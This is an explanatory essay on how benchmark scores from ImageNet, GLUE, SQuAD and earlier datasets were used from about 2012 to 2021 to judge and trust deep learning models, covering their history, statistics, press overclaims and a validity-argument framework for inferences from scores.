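# Benchmark scores as grounds for trusting deep learning models in the ImageNet and GLUE era

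## Held-out tests, leaderboards, ImageNet and GLUE

In machine learning, a benchmark is a task with a fixed dataset, a scoring rule and usually a public ranking of the models tested on it. From about 2012 to 2021, researchers and the public judged deep learning models (neural networks with many layers, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules) largely by their benchmark scores. The two best-known benchmarks were ImageNet, for recognizing objects in photographs, and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), for English sentences. Many people took a high score as evidence that a model could see or understand, and some took it as a reason to rely on the model. The strength of that reason depends first on how people produced the scores.

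### Training data and test data

A developer starts with examples whose answers are known, such as photographs labeled with the name of an object. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs on these examples match the answers. This proves little, because a model with enough parameters can memorize each answer. Developers therefore keep some examples, called the held-out test set, out of training and use them only to count the model's mistakes.

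The error rate on a test set estimates the error rate on further examples from the same source, provided that each test example was drawn independently from that source (the examples are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.) and that nobody used the test examples to build the model. Hardt and Recht (2021) explain in their machine learning textbook, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, that the likely gap between the two rates shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the usual 95% margin is about 0.2 percentage points with 100,000 test examples and about 5 points with 146. The benchmarks below include test sets of both sizes.

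The condition that nobody has used the test examples is hard to meet. A developer who tests a model, looks at the score, changes the model and tests again is fitting it to the test set, even if no test example enters the training data. Richard Duda and Peter Hart warned against this "training on the testing data" in their 1973 textbook. According to Hardt and Recht, popular test sets often go through tens of thousands of evaluations. Competition organizers try to limit the damage by keeping the test answers secret. The company Kaggle also bases the final ranking on a second secret set that is not used for the running leaderboard.

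Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem, which specifies what the model has to predict; a standard dataset, split into training and evaluation sets; a metric; and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. Their example is MNIST, in which the learning problem is to identify the handwritten digit, 0 to 9, in a small grayscale image. The most common version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and the metric is accuracy, the share of test images that a model identifies correctly. For several years Yann LeCun, one of the dataset's creators, kept an informal leaderboard on his website.

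### From punch cards to MNIST

In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky built a scanner at Bell Labs and recorded 1,800 handwritten characters, the 26 capital letters and 10 digits as written by 50 people. Each character was stored on punch cards as a 12 by 12 grid of black or white dots. Hardt and Recht regard this dataset as the first machine learning benchmark. It became one after Highleyman and Kamentsky tried Woody Bledsoe's recognition method and could not reproduce his results. Bledsoe asked for the data, and Highleyman mailed him the cards. Bledsoe trained on 40 of the writers and tested on the other 10, which may be the first use of a train-test split, and got about 60% of the characters wrong. Chao Kong Chow at the Burroughs Corporation used the same split and got 41.7% wrong. A team at the Stanford Research Institute later reduced the error to 31.7% but still judged it far too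 high for practical use. Highleyman wrote the first formal study of train-test splits in his 1961 dissertation, but he left the field soon after, and probably fewer than twenty copies of his data ever circulated.

The method came back in the 1980s as a remedy for artificial intelligence's record of broken promises. Freiesleben and Zezulka recall that in 1966, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. By the mid-1980s, many funders had become reluctant to pay for such projects. In response, Charles Wayne, a program manager at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, proposed stricter evaluation. He had the National Institute of Standards and Technology prepare shared speech datasets and graded the projects in his program by how well their systems recognized the speech. One of these datasets, TIMIT,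 first came out on CD-ROM in December 1988, with 6,300 utterances by 630 speakers and a fixed split into training and test data.

This arrangement became known as the common task framework. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), drawing on the linguist Mark Liberman's history of the framework, gives Fred Jelinek of IBM a large share of the credit alongside Wayne. The statistician David Donoho described its ingredients in 2017. Ustyuzhanin and Carlens (2023) summarize them in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* as a public training dataset, competitors who all try to infer a prediction rule from it, and a referee who runs each rule on test data hidden from the competitors and reports the score automatically.

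The computational linguist Kenneth Church wrote that Wayne's scheme made a project "glamour-and-deceit-proof", since funders could now measure progress over time. He also noticed that researchers who had at first objected to two tests a year began to test themselves every hour. A funder such as DARPA, which has to decide which of two systems is better, can tolerate a test that is too easy or contains some wrong answers, as long as the faults affect both systems equally. Someone who plans to rely on the winning system cannot, because they need to know how large its error is as well as how it ranks.

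Academic machine learning researchers began using shared test data at about the same time. In 1987, David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put a collection of datasets online so that he could compare his algorithms with those of others. It grew into the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Researchers adopted it quickly, but some later complained about its effects. At a workshop of the field's main conference in 1995, Lorenza Saitta attacked the repository for letting people publish dull papers that reported small gains in score from small variations on known algorithms.

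MNIST followed in 1998. Census Bureau employees had written the original training digits, and high school students the test digits. The creators of MNIST mixed the two groups before splitting the data again, so that training and test digits came from the same source, as the statistical argument requires. The test therefore no longer measured whether a model could solve the harder problem of reading handwriting from a population it had not seen in training. In February 1999, LeCun's leaderboard ranged from 12.0% error for a simple linear classifier to 0.7% for the best neural network. Current methods reach an accuracy of about 99.87%, and researchers regard the task as solved.

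### ImageNet and its yearly challenge

ImageNet began as an attempt to collect photographs for most of the nouns in English. Its creators took the categories from WordNet, a lexical database that puts synonyms such as "car" and "automobile" into one entry and arranges the entries in a hierarchy, with "chair" under "furniture". By August 2014 the collection held about 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories.

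Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe how the team collected and labelled the images. For each category, the team sent the WordNet synonyms to several image search engines. Each engine returns only a few hundred to about a thousand pictures per query, so the team also used longer queries ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, then read a definition of the category and marked the pictures that contained the object. Several workers voted on each picture, and the team asked for more votes in difficult categories, such as Burmese cats, than in easier ones, such as cats in general. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part.

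The workers confirmed or rejected a name that a search engine had already attached to the picture, whereas a model has to find the name without that hint. The organizers checked 1,500 of the test images by hand and found 5 wrong labels, so they estimated the labeling precision at 99.7%.

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a yearly competition from 2010 to 2017, used a small part of this material. When researchers say "ImageNet", they usually mean the data for one of its tasks, the 2012 classification task, in which a model has to name an object in each photograph. There are 1,000 categories, and no category contains another. About 120 are dog breeds, because the organizers wanted to test fine distinctions. Only three are kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). The training set has 1,281,167 images, the validation set has 50,000 for comparing versions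 of a model during development, and the test set has 100,000. The organizers collected the validation and test images for the competition, using the same method as for the rest, and divided them at random between the two sets. Teams received the test images without labels, submitted their predictions and learned the results when the competition closed.

Each image carries one label, even if it shows several things. A picture with the label "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a model that answers "apple" has made no real mistake. The organizers therefore allowed five guesses per image and counted the answer as correct if one of them matched the label. In symbols, with N test images, let d(i, j) be 0 if guess j for image i matches the label and 1 if it does not. The top-5 error is

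error = (1/N) · Σᵢ minⱼ d(i, j)

where the minimum runs over the five guesses, so that a single hit is enough to bring an image's error to 0. Top-1 error counts only the model's first guess. Top-5 and top-1 accuracy are the corresponding shares of correct answers.

Top-1 and top-5 error can differ greatly. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, reports that the network now known as AlexNet had a top-1 error of 37.5% and a top-5 error of 17.0% on the 2010 test images. Allowing five guesses avoids penalizing a model for naming a second object in the image, such as an apple next to a strawberry, but it also hides a failure to distinguish between five similar breeds of dog. Russakovsky and colleagues report that top-1 error, top-5 error and a third measure, which penalized remote confusions more than near ones,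 all ranked the competitors in the same order, so the organizers used only top-5 error from 2012 on. That is a sound reason for a competition, but top-5 error doesn't show readers how often the model's actual answer is wrong.

| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC Labs America and partners: hand-designed image features with a simple classifier | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe: same general approach | 25.8% |
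| 2012 | AlexNet, University of Toronto: deep neural network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai: several deep networks averaged | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, Google: deeper network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet, Microsoft Research: up to 152 layers | 3.57% |

AlexNet's winning error rate is reported as 16.4% or 15.3% because the Toronto team reached the first with the training data that the organizers supplied and the second with additional ImageNet pictures. The paper's abstract gives 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The 16.4% figure is the right one to compare with other years, whose winners also competed on the supplied data. Clarifai, for instance, won on the supplied data but had a better result, 11.2%, with outside data. By either figure, the error rate fell far more than it had the year before, and the result persuaded many who had doubted neural networks. The vast majority of the 24 teams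 in the 2013 competition entered deep networks.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports that year's competition result, which came from an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are combined. Clarifai's 2013 result also came from an ensemble. A developer who uses only one of these networks in a product should not expect the winning score. The competition ended in 2017, when Jie Hu, Li Shen and Gang Sun achieved a top-5 error of 2.25%. At that rate, none of the five guesses matched the label for about 2,250 of the 100,000 test images.

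### GLUE

Research on language had no single benchmark of this standing until 2018, when *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing datasets into one test. Most language models then did one task and struggled with text from outside their domain. Wang and colleagues wanted to encourage general models, with an understanding "beyond the detection of superficial correspondences between inputs and outputs". They included some tasks with very little training data so that a model would do well only if it carried over knowledge from elsewhere.

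Several of the nine tasks are forms of natural language inference (NLI). The model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open, which is labeled "neutral". For example, the premise "A woman is repairing a bicycle outside a shop" entails "Someone is working on a bicycle", contradicts "The woman is asleep" and leaves "The woman owns the bicycle" open.

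| Task | What the model decides | Training examples | Test examples | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | whether a string of words is a grammatical sentence | 8,500 | 1,000 | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 67,000 | 1,800 | accuracy |
| MRPC | whether two sentences from the news mean the same | 3,700 | 1,700 | accuracy and F1 |
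| STS-B | how similar two sentences are, from 1 to 5 | 7,000 | 1,400 | two correlations |
| QQP | whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 364,000 | 391,000 | accuracy and F1 |
| MNLI | entailment, contradiction or neutral, for text from ten kinds of source | 393,000 | 20,000 | accuracy |
| QNLI | whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a question | 105,000 | 5,400 | accuracy |
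| RTE | whether one sentence entails another | 2,500 | 3,000 | accuracy |
| WNLI | whether a sentence still follows once a noun has replaced its pronoun | 634 | 146 | accuracy |

(F1 combines two rates: how many of the true cases a model finds, and how many of the cases it reports are true. The Matthews correlation is 0 for uninformed guessing and 1 for perfect answers.)

Teams ran their models on the test sentences and uploaded the answers to the GLUE website, which scored them. Only four of the nine tasks (CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI) had private test labels. People outside the project could already obtain the labels for the other five, so those tasks were less protected against misuse.

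The GLUE leaderboard ranked models by the plain average of their nine task scores. For tasks with two measures, the website averaged those first. This gives every task the same weight whatever its size. WNLI has 146 test examples and QQP has 391,000, so one WNLI example affects the overall score about as much as 2,700 QQP examples. The average also mixes scales. A model that guesses blindly gets about 0 on CoLA and about 50 on a balanced yes-or-no task, while one that always answers "not entailed" on WNLI gets 65. A GLUE score of 80 therefore doesn't mean that a model is right in 80% of cases, and it doesn't measure performance on any population of sentences that a user might meet.

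Wang and colleagues knew that one number hides a good deal, so they added a diagnostic set that does not count toward the average. Experts wrote its 1,100 NLI examples by hand and tagged each with the phenomena it tests, under four headings: word meaning, sentence structure, logic and knowledge. They changed as little as possible between the two sentences of a pair, so that superficial cues would not give away the answer, and labeled each pair in both directions. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying," but the second sentence leaves open whether the first is true. Wang and colleagues offered the set as a tool for analyzing errors and warned that results on it would not reflect performance in applications.

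Wang and colleagues were similarly careful about the tasks they had converted. WNLI comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a system has to work out what a pronoun refers to, and QNLI comes from a dataset in which a system has to find the answer to a question in a paragraph. Both GLUE versions score each sentence pair separately, and Wang and colleagues point out that a model's score on them does not correspond systematically to its score on the original tasks.

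Most models that later competed on GLUE were trained in two stages, and BERT, which Google researchers presented in late 2018, is the standard example. In pretraining, its developers had the network guess hidden words in a very large body of text, which needs no human labels. In fine-tuning, they added a small output layer and continued training on labeled examples of one task. Image researchers had been doing something similar with ImageNet for years. According to Hardt and Recht, when the challenge data was used in real applications, it was often for pretraining. A developer who needed other categories reused the features that a network had learned from ImageNet's 1,000. The ImageNet score then describes the network before it was adapted, and the developer needs a new test for the product. BERT's developers fine-tuned a separate copy for each GLUE task except WNLI, for which they submitted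 the more common answer every time. BERT's overall GLUE score therefore describes a set of fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network rather than a single model.

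## What high scores were taken to show

From 2012 to 2021, people used high benchmark scores to support four claims: that one method is better than another, that the field is making progress, that a model can do the task (see, read, understand), and that someone can rely on the model. Scores on a shared test set are direct evidence for the first claim, because every method is tested on the same examples. They are less direct evidence for the other three. Company statements and news reports still sometimes moved, within a few sentences, from a higher score to the claim that a model could read, and then to its use in answering patients' questions.

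### AlexNet and the skeptics

Before 2012, most machine learning researchers preferred other methods to neural networks. Koch and Peterson (2024) explain why in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research based on 45 interviews, archives and publication counts. Networks were slow to train on ordinary processors and needed a lot of fiddling, and nobody could guarantee that training would find the best solution. Support vector machines, which separate two groups of examples by the widest possible margin, performed well and came with mathematical guarantees. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) adds that many researchers thought deep networks lacked theoretical elegance.

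The abstract of the AlexNet paper only compares the network's error rate with the runner-up's. In a 2015 review in *Nature*, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton (one of AlexNet's creators) went further and called the result the catalyst of the deep learning revolution. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), a collection of researchers' views, Andrew Gordon Wilson remembers "a lot of stigma around deep learning". He thinks that only striking results on a benchmark most researchers understood could change minds, and that without such benchmarks acceptance might have taken many more years.

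The comparison was hard to fault, because all teams faced the same test images and AlexNet's lead of about ten points was far larger than the sampling margin. The reason for the lead is less obvious. Koch and Peterson point out that AlexNet had nearly the same design as a network that LeCun built in 1989. LeCun's network had three hidden layers and about 10,000 parameters, while training on graphics cards, which was new, allowed the Toronto team to use eight layers and 60 million parameters. Other kinds of model could not exploit the cards, or a dataset of that size, to the same extent. The contest therefore compared whole packages of method, hardware and data. The result showed that deep networks were practical, which critics had disputed. Critics had also complained that nobody could prove much about deep networks, and the result did not change that, but the researchers who switched to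 them had decided that this mattered less.

### Scores as a record of progress

People who build benchmarks usually say they hope to move a field forward. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) cites ImageNet as a famous example of a dataset that did this, and offers a new dataset for reading comprehension. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, has 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Paid workers read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the words that answered each one. A model receives the paragraph and a question and has to pick out the answer.

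In the SQuAD paper, a simple word-matching program gets an F1 score of 20% (F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words), the creators' own model gets 51.0%, and people get 86.8%. Within four months of the dataset's release, another team had reached about 70%. Rajpurkar and colleagues concluded that there was plenty of room for improvement. The scores support this claim well, because it is about how much progress research still had to make on this dataset.

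According to Koch and Peterson, researchers came to read small gains in a series of such scores as the steady accumulation that the historian Thomas Kuhn called normal science, and large jumps as major innovations. But a large jump may not reflect a major new idea, as AlexNet's resemblance to the 1989 network suggests. When Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, revisited that older network in 2022, he found that "not much has changed in 33 years on the macro level", apart from scale. Performance had improved enormously over the same period. That is clearly progress in engineering, but it shows less progress in explaining why the networks work.

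### From a reading test to reading

Wang and colleagues hoped that GLUE would lead to models with a general understanding of language, as its full name suggests. But they describe it as rewarding good performance on a "circumscribed set of tasks", and contrast it with a more ambitious benchmark whose creators wanted to turn all of language understanding into question answering. They chose existing datasets because researchers already considered them challenging and interesting.

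In 2018, Wang and colleagues concluded from their best model's low scores that the field needed better general systems. Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones, because a model that fails at many simple sentence tasks lacks a general understanding of English, whereas a model that succeeds may understand or may have found some other way to the answers. In *AI as a Sport*, Orr and Kang (2024) object to the grand language around both benchmarks, including the ambition of ImageNet's creators to "map out the entire world of objects". *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* had raised the same objection in 2021.

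Claims that models had beaten people at image recognition went back to 2015. The best-known case for language came in January 2018, when systems from Alibaba and Microsoft passed the human score on SQuAD. Alibaba's system scored 82.44 and Microsoft's 82.650, compared with 82.304 for people, on exact match, the percentage of questions for which an answer matches a reference answer word for word.

Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), a Bloomberg story, reported the news on January 15. Lee (2018), in *Microsoft, Alibaba AI programs beat humans in a Stanford reading test*, described reading as the next area, after chess and Go, where machines had beaten humans, and added, "The robots are coming." GeekWire said machines were becoming better readers. The companies had encouraged this coverage. In *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, published on Alibaba's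 own news site, Alizila, the company's chief scientist for language processing, Luo Si, speaks of "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension".

The numbers were weak evidence even for the narrow claim. Alibaba's lead over the human score was 0.136 points, or about 14 questions in 10,000. The SQuAD test set covers a tenth of the articles, or roughly 10,000 questions, and the usual 95% margin for a score near 82% on that many questions is about 0.75 points. Fortune reported that the system had answered more than 100,000 questions, but that is the size of the whole dataset, most of which is training material.

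The larger problem was calling the task "reading". Luo said that machines could now answer objective questions such as "what causes rain" with high accuracy. In a similar example from the SQuAD paper, the question is what causes precipitation to fall, the paragraph states that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the correct answer is "gravity". A person who wants to know what causes rain does not usually have a paragraph that contains the answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues had written that their questions were more constrained than the interpretive ones in advanced standardized tests. They examined 192 examples by hand and found that 13.6% required combining information from several sentences.

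Two weeks after the headlines, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact concluded in *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) that computers were not getting better than humans at reading, and that the result was an academic milestone rather than a practical one. The article quotes one of SQuAD's creators, who considered even elementary school comprehension tests harder. It also quotes Yoav Goldberg, a language researcher at Bar-Ilan University, who explained that the human score was meant to check the quality of the dataset. The workers whose answers produced that score had about 24 seconds per question.

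Rajpurkar and colleagues had called the task reading comprehension before the press did, and had introduced it as one that requires understanding of language and knowledge about the world. Specialists knew that the phrase referred to a particular exercise with paragraphs and highlighted answers, but most newspaper readers had no reason to suspect this.

Luo also told reporters that the technology could gradually move into customer service, museum tutorials and online responses to patients' medical inquiries, "decreasing the need for human input in an unprecedented way". Alibaba had already used the underlying technology for several years to answer shoppers during its annual sale, which was better evidence for customer service than a test score. The announcement on Alizila cites no trial on patients' questions. A correct answer in SQuAD is a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph, so the score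 doesn't measure how often or how badly the system would mislead a patient.

Companies that sold products may not have shared this confidence in scores. Preetum Nakkiran, another researcher in the collection by Goldblum and colleagues, had the impression that industry had long used finer measures, even for image classification, because anyone who deploys a model has to test it under different settings and list the ways it fails.

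### Why scores carried authority

A test set takes almost no effort to reuse once it has been built, and this influenced the choice of tasks. Rajpurkar and colleagues required every SQuAD answer to be a span of text from the paragraph, partly because such answers are easier to grade than free-form ones. This rule also made the test less like ordinary reading. The machine learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho complains that laziness leads his field to spend too much effort on problems whose answers can be checked by a simple comparison. These problems also have the most data, so models do well on them from the start.

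Scores also let researchers compare models, which kept established benchmarks in use. Orr and Kang describe how an ordinary dataset becomes a standard. A team picks it because it is convenient or available, the team's paper attracts citations, and later teams have to use the same data to compare their results. Eventually, researchers treat frequent use as a sign that others have vetted the dataset. A benchmark can thus gain considerable authority before anyone has checked whether it measures the intended ability.

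Scores appealed to funders because reading one took no expertise. Orr and Kang draw on the historian Theodore Porter, who argued that numbers help parties who distrust each other to do business. A program manager at DARPA no longer had to take an engineer's word that a project was on track. Scores were convenient for reviewers too, who could disagree about what intelligence is or whether neural networks resemble brains and still agree on which score was higher. According to Koch and Peterson, a state-of-the-art score became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at major machine learning venues.

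### Narrower standards and a competitive sport

Koch and Peterson think this agreement had a downside for the field. They distinguish two ways of judging scientific work. In the "organic" way, researchers judge a contribution over months or years, through peer review, citation and adoption, and weigh its accuracy against its simplicity, efficiency, explanatory value and fit with theory. In the "formal" way, a central test measures one value or a few and gives a quick result. Most sciences use both, with formal tests mainly for applications such as clinical trials. Koch and Peterson argue that AI researchers came to judge even basic work by a formal test of predictive accuracy alone.

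For about two decades, researchers continued to use other standards alongside accuracy. Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's first journal, asked for theoretical and psychological evaluation as well as test results. Papers often included learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples, so readers could see when a method had the advantage of learning from little data. Tables that report only accuracy have largely replaced these curves. The theories of the time also tied accuracy to other values. Under Leslie Valiant's theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, methods had to work with limited data and computing time, and Vladimir Vapnik's statistical learning theory linked good predictions to simplicity.

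After AlexNet, larger networks and datasets kept producing better scores, and the safest course for researchers was to make small improvements to the current best model. Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht protested in 2017 by comparing deep learning to alchemy as they accepted an award for a decade-old paper at the field's main conference. LeCun replied that avoiding methods that work better merely because theory has not caught up with them is like looking for lost keys under a street light. Koch and Peterson think his answer shows the strength of what they call an epistemic monoculture. If accuracy is the only value that counts, slow institutions such as theory and peer review become optional.

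To measure the narrowing, they estimated publication rates for five approaches from 90,000 papers at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. Research on neural networks grew rapidly from 2013, while research on the other approaches stayed roughly level and so became a smaller share of the field. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) restates this finding by saying that older approaches "rapidly faded away", although researchers kept publishing on them at roughly the same rate.

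The counts also cannot separate the influence of benchmarks from that of money and hardware. Koch and Peterson themselves give much of the credit to technology companies, which had the data and processors for very large networks. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes a cycle in which benchmarks rewarded the accuracy at which deep learning excelled, and researchers found it harder to judge deep networks by anything else because the networks were so opaque. This account seems more plausible than one in which benchmarks alone caused the damage.

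Orr and Kang, who are more interested in competition, compare a benchmark dataset to a professional basketball court. Because every court has the same lines, a win in Toronto counts the same as a win in New Orleans. The lines are a convention, and players who train for them get better at basketball as the rules define it. In the same way, a leaderboard reduces vague ideas such as "performance" and "progress" to a number and a rank. People then forget how provisional the standard was. Bill Highleyman, whose punch cards were the first shared test data, called them an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard".

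Orr and Kang's main example is the Netflix Prize. In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs, offered $1 million for a program that could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own. It released 100 million ratings by about 480,000 customers and kept a private test set. A team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos passed the 10% mark on June 26, 2009, and won. Netflix never used the winning system, which Orr and Kang describe as a combination of 104 algorithms. Two of the company's engineers later wrote that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". Netflix had also started streaming films in 2007 and could see what people watched, paused and abandoned, which made predicted star ratings less useful.

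The leaderboard correctly showed which system predicted the ratings best. Netflix also had to decide whether that system was worth running, and it had the engineers and internal data to do so. A hospital or small firm that buys a model because of its rank may have neither.

### The case for shared tests

Defenders of benchmarks ask what people relied on before, and Koch and Peterson, although critical of benchmarks, describe much of it. In the early 1960s J. C. R. Licklider, who directed computing research at DARPA (then ARPA), wanted to fund people rather than projects. MIT received $2.2 million in 1963, and for three decades a few elite universities received two to three million dollars a year with few conditions. Edward Feigenbaum, a beneficiary, recalled that outsiders saw the system as political, and that students of the leading figures were "in". Program managers often lacked the expertise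 to assess the work, and the researchers kept a code of silence to avoid embarrassing one another in front of them. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, managers judged projects partly by the "body language, perspiration, and nervousness" of the speakers.

Under these conditions, promises were easy to make. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Researchers demonstrated their programs on toy problems, such as stacking virtual blocks, and assumed that success would carry over to harder ones, which it rarely did. In the 1980s, investors put money into expert systems, which apply hand-written rules, for tasks as ambitious as medical diagnosis. One such program diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had written a rule to exclude it. Funders withdrew their money when the promises were not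 met.

A shared test could quickly expose a weak claim. Orr and Kang report that Woody Bledsoe and a colleague had announced 78.4% accuracy for the method that Highleyman and Kamentsky had been unable to reproduce, but that it reached 19.6% on the punch-card data.

Shared tests could also win acceptance for a method that experts looked down on. In 1987, in the first of DARPA's speech recognition contests under what became the common task framework, a statistical system from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University. The BBN system estimated the most probable words from recorded examples, an approach that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", as John Makhoul, who helped to build it, remembers. It won clearly the next year, when five more teams took part. The results settled a dispute that years of argument had not, even though the measure was crude,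 ignoring meaning and counting a trivial word as much as an important one.

This history also complicates the charge of monoculture. During the 1990s and 2000s, researchers competed for accuracy with decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks, and none displaced the others. Koch and Peterson explain that the common measure allowed the field to flourish without agreement on the best approach, because any algorithm with state-of-the-art results was worth considering. The Netflix Prize drew about 40,000 teams, including doctoral students and hobbyists, whom the older system of grants to a few laboratories would have left out. The field became less open when good scores began to require very large networks. In 2022, the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion.

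Researchers who defend benchmarks today seldom claim that the tests were well designed. Max Welling says that solid benchmarking keeps the field honest, but he also asks for better measures than the simple ones academics use. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* says that by the rules of statistics, benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." Statisticians would have locked the test sets in a vault, whereas machine learning researchers put them on the internet and competed over them for years.

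Wilson is grateful that his colleagues gave up their doubts about deep learning when the evidence went against them. He also argues that good performance on the standard benchmarks has served as a proxy for good performance on related problems. DARPA's contests and the AlexNet result show that a shared test can correct expert opinion about which method is better, but only tests on data outside the benchmark can support Wilson's claim about related problems.

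## The steps from a test score to trust

Claims about related problems, about what a model understands or about where someone could use it all go beyond the score itself. Freiesleben and Zezulka, whose paper the journal *Philosophy of Science* accepted in August 2026, work out what each kind of claim needs. They write the general pattern as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for additional assumptions and I for the conclusion. The scores alone do not imply I. Someone who quotes a score and leaves A unstated gives readers nothing to check.

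The approach comes from educational testing. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) reports that the standards of three American professional associations define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. By this definition, a test's validity depends on how its scores are interpreted and used. A vocabulary test may be good evidence of a student's vocabulary but poor evidence of their fitness for law school.

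Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) describes how to check such an interpretation. The tester first writes out the argument from the answers to the conclusion, with the assumptions behind each step, and then looks for evidence for and against those assumptions. More ambitious conclusions need more support. Kane compares the steps to the spans of a bridge, which no one can cross if one span fails. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt this method to benchmarks. A researcher who finds a weak assumption should narrow the conclusion and go through the argument again.

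Some psychologists, including Denny Borsboom, instead define a test as valid if differences in the ability cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka think the two accounts are compatible, because Borsboom's concerns what validity is and Kane's concerns how to establish it.

Suppose a nature reserve has camera traps, which take a picture whenever something moves in front of them. The staff want software that names the animal in each picture, and a developer offers them a classifier with a top-1 accuracy of 85% on ImageNet. Four inferences lead from this score to a decision to use the classifier.

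| Inference | From | To | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | score on the test set | expected score on new examples from the same source | the test data are independent of the model; the examples are i.i.d.; there are enough of them |
| Extrapolation | expected score on the benchmark | scores on other relevant data | performance is similar across related problems and data sources; the score is informative about other relevant metrics |
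| Conceptualization | performance on benchmarks | ability at the task they stand for | the learning problem captures the task; the data represent its categories; the metric reflects success at it |
| Decision | ability at the task | using the model for a purpose | the decision rule reflects costs and benefits; it is fair across subgroups; it has no harmful wider effects |

The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, and in some cases weaker ones will do.

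### Generalization: more pictures of the same kind

The error that a model makes on a test set is its empirical error. For n test images, where xᵢ is an image and yᵢ its label, it is

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's prediction, and the metric ℓ assigns a number to each prediction. For top-1 error, ℓ is 0 if the prediction matches the label and 1 otherwise, so the formula gives the share of predictions that are wrong. The classifier in the example has an empirical error of 0.15.

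The expected error is

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

where X and Y are a random image and its label from the source of the test data, and E denotes the average over all such pairs. Nobody can calculate this number directly, because that would take an endless supply of labeled images. But if the test data are independent of the model and i.i.d., the law of large numbers guarantees that the empirical error approaches it as n grows.

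ImageNet's test set is large enough that the margin of error for overall accuracy is only a fraction of a point. The margin for a single category is much wider because the test set has only about 100 images of each. If the classifier is right on 85 of 100 pictures of one species, the margin is about 7 points. The reserve may care about only a few species, so the precision of the overall score doesn't help it much.

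Secret test labels and a limit on submissions are evidence for the first condition. Signs that the developer chose the model by its test score, or trained it on test images, are evidence against it. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that reusing a test set does not always invalidate the estimate but can widen the margin of error considerably, so that the test needs more images for the same precision. They consider the generalization inference well supported for ImageNet, though they still have some concern about its years of reuse.

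The i.i.d. condition can't be tested directly, but it limits the conclusion to one source of data, here the web pictures that ImageNet's creators found through search engines and had workers confirm. Even if all three conditions hold, the 15% error rate applies only to more pictures of this kind, not to those a motion-triggered camera takes at night.

### Extrapolation: pictures from the reserve

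Camera-trap pictures look different from most pictures on the web. *WildIng* (2026), which presents a model for recognizing animals in unfamiliar regions, describes a collection from the southwestern United States with several problems: the light is often poor, moving animals are blurred, plants or the edge of the frame hide part of the body, and some animals stand so close to the camera that their proportions look wrong. The reserve's species may also be missing from ImageNet's 1,000 categories. If so, the developer would fine-tune the network on labeled camera-trap pictures, and the ImageNet score would matter only if networks with higher scores also did better after fine-tuning.

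Freiesleben and Zezulka find good evidence that models keep their ImageNet ranking on many other datasets. In 2019, Simon Kornblith and two colleagues compared 16 networks on ImageNet and on a group of other image datasets, and the ranking carried over almost perfectly. But the scores themselves often change a great deal between datasets, and they fell when researchers collected new test images in the same way as the old ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore recommend concluding only that a model that ranks above another on ImageNet will probably rank above it on other image classification benchmarks too, though a high ImageNet score does not predict a model's error rate elsewhere.

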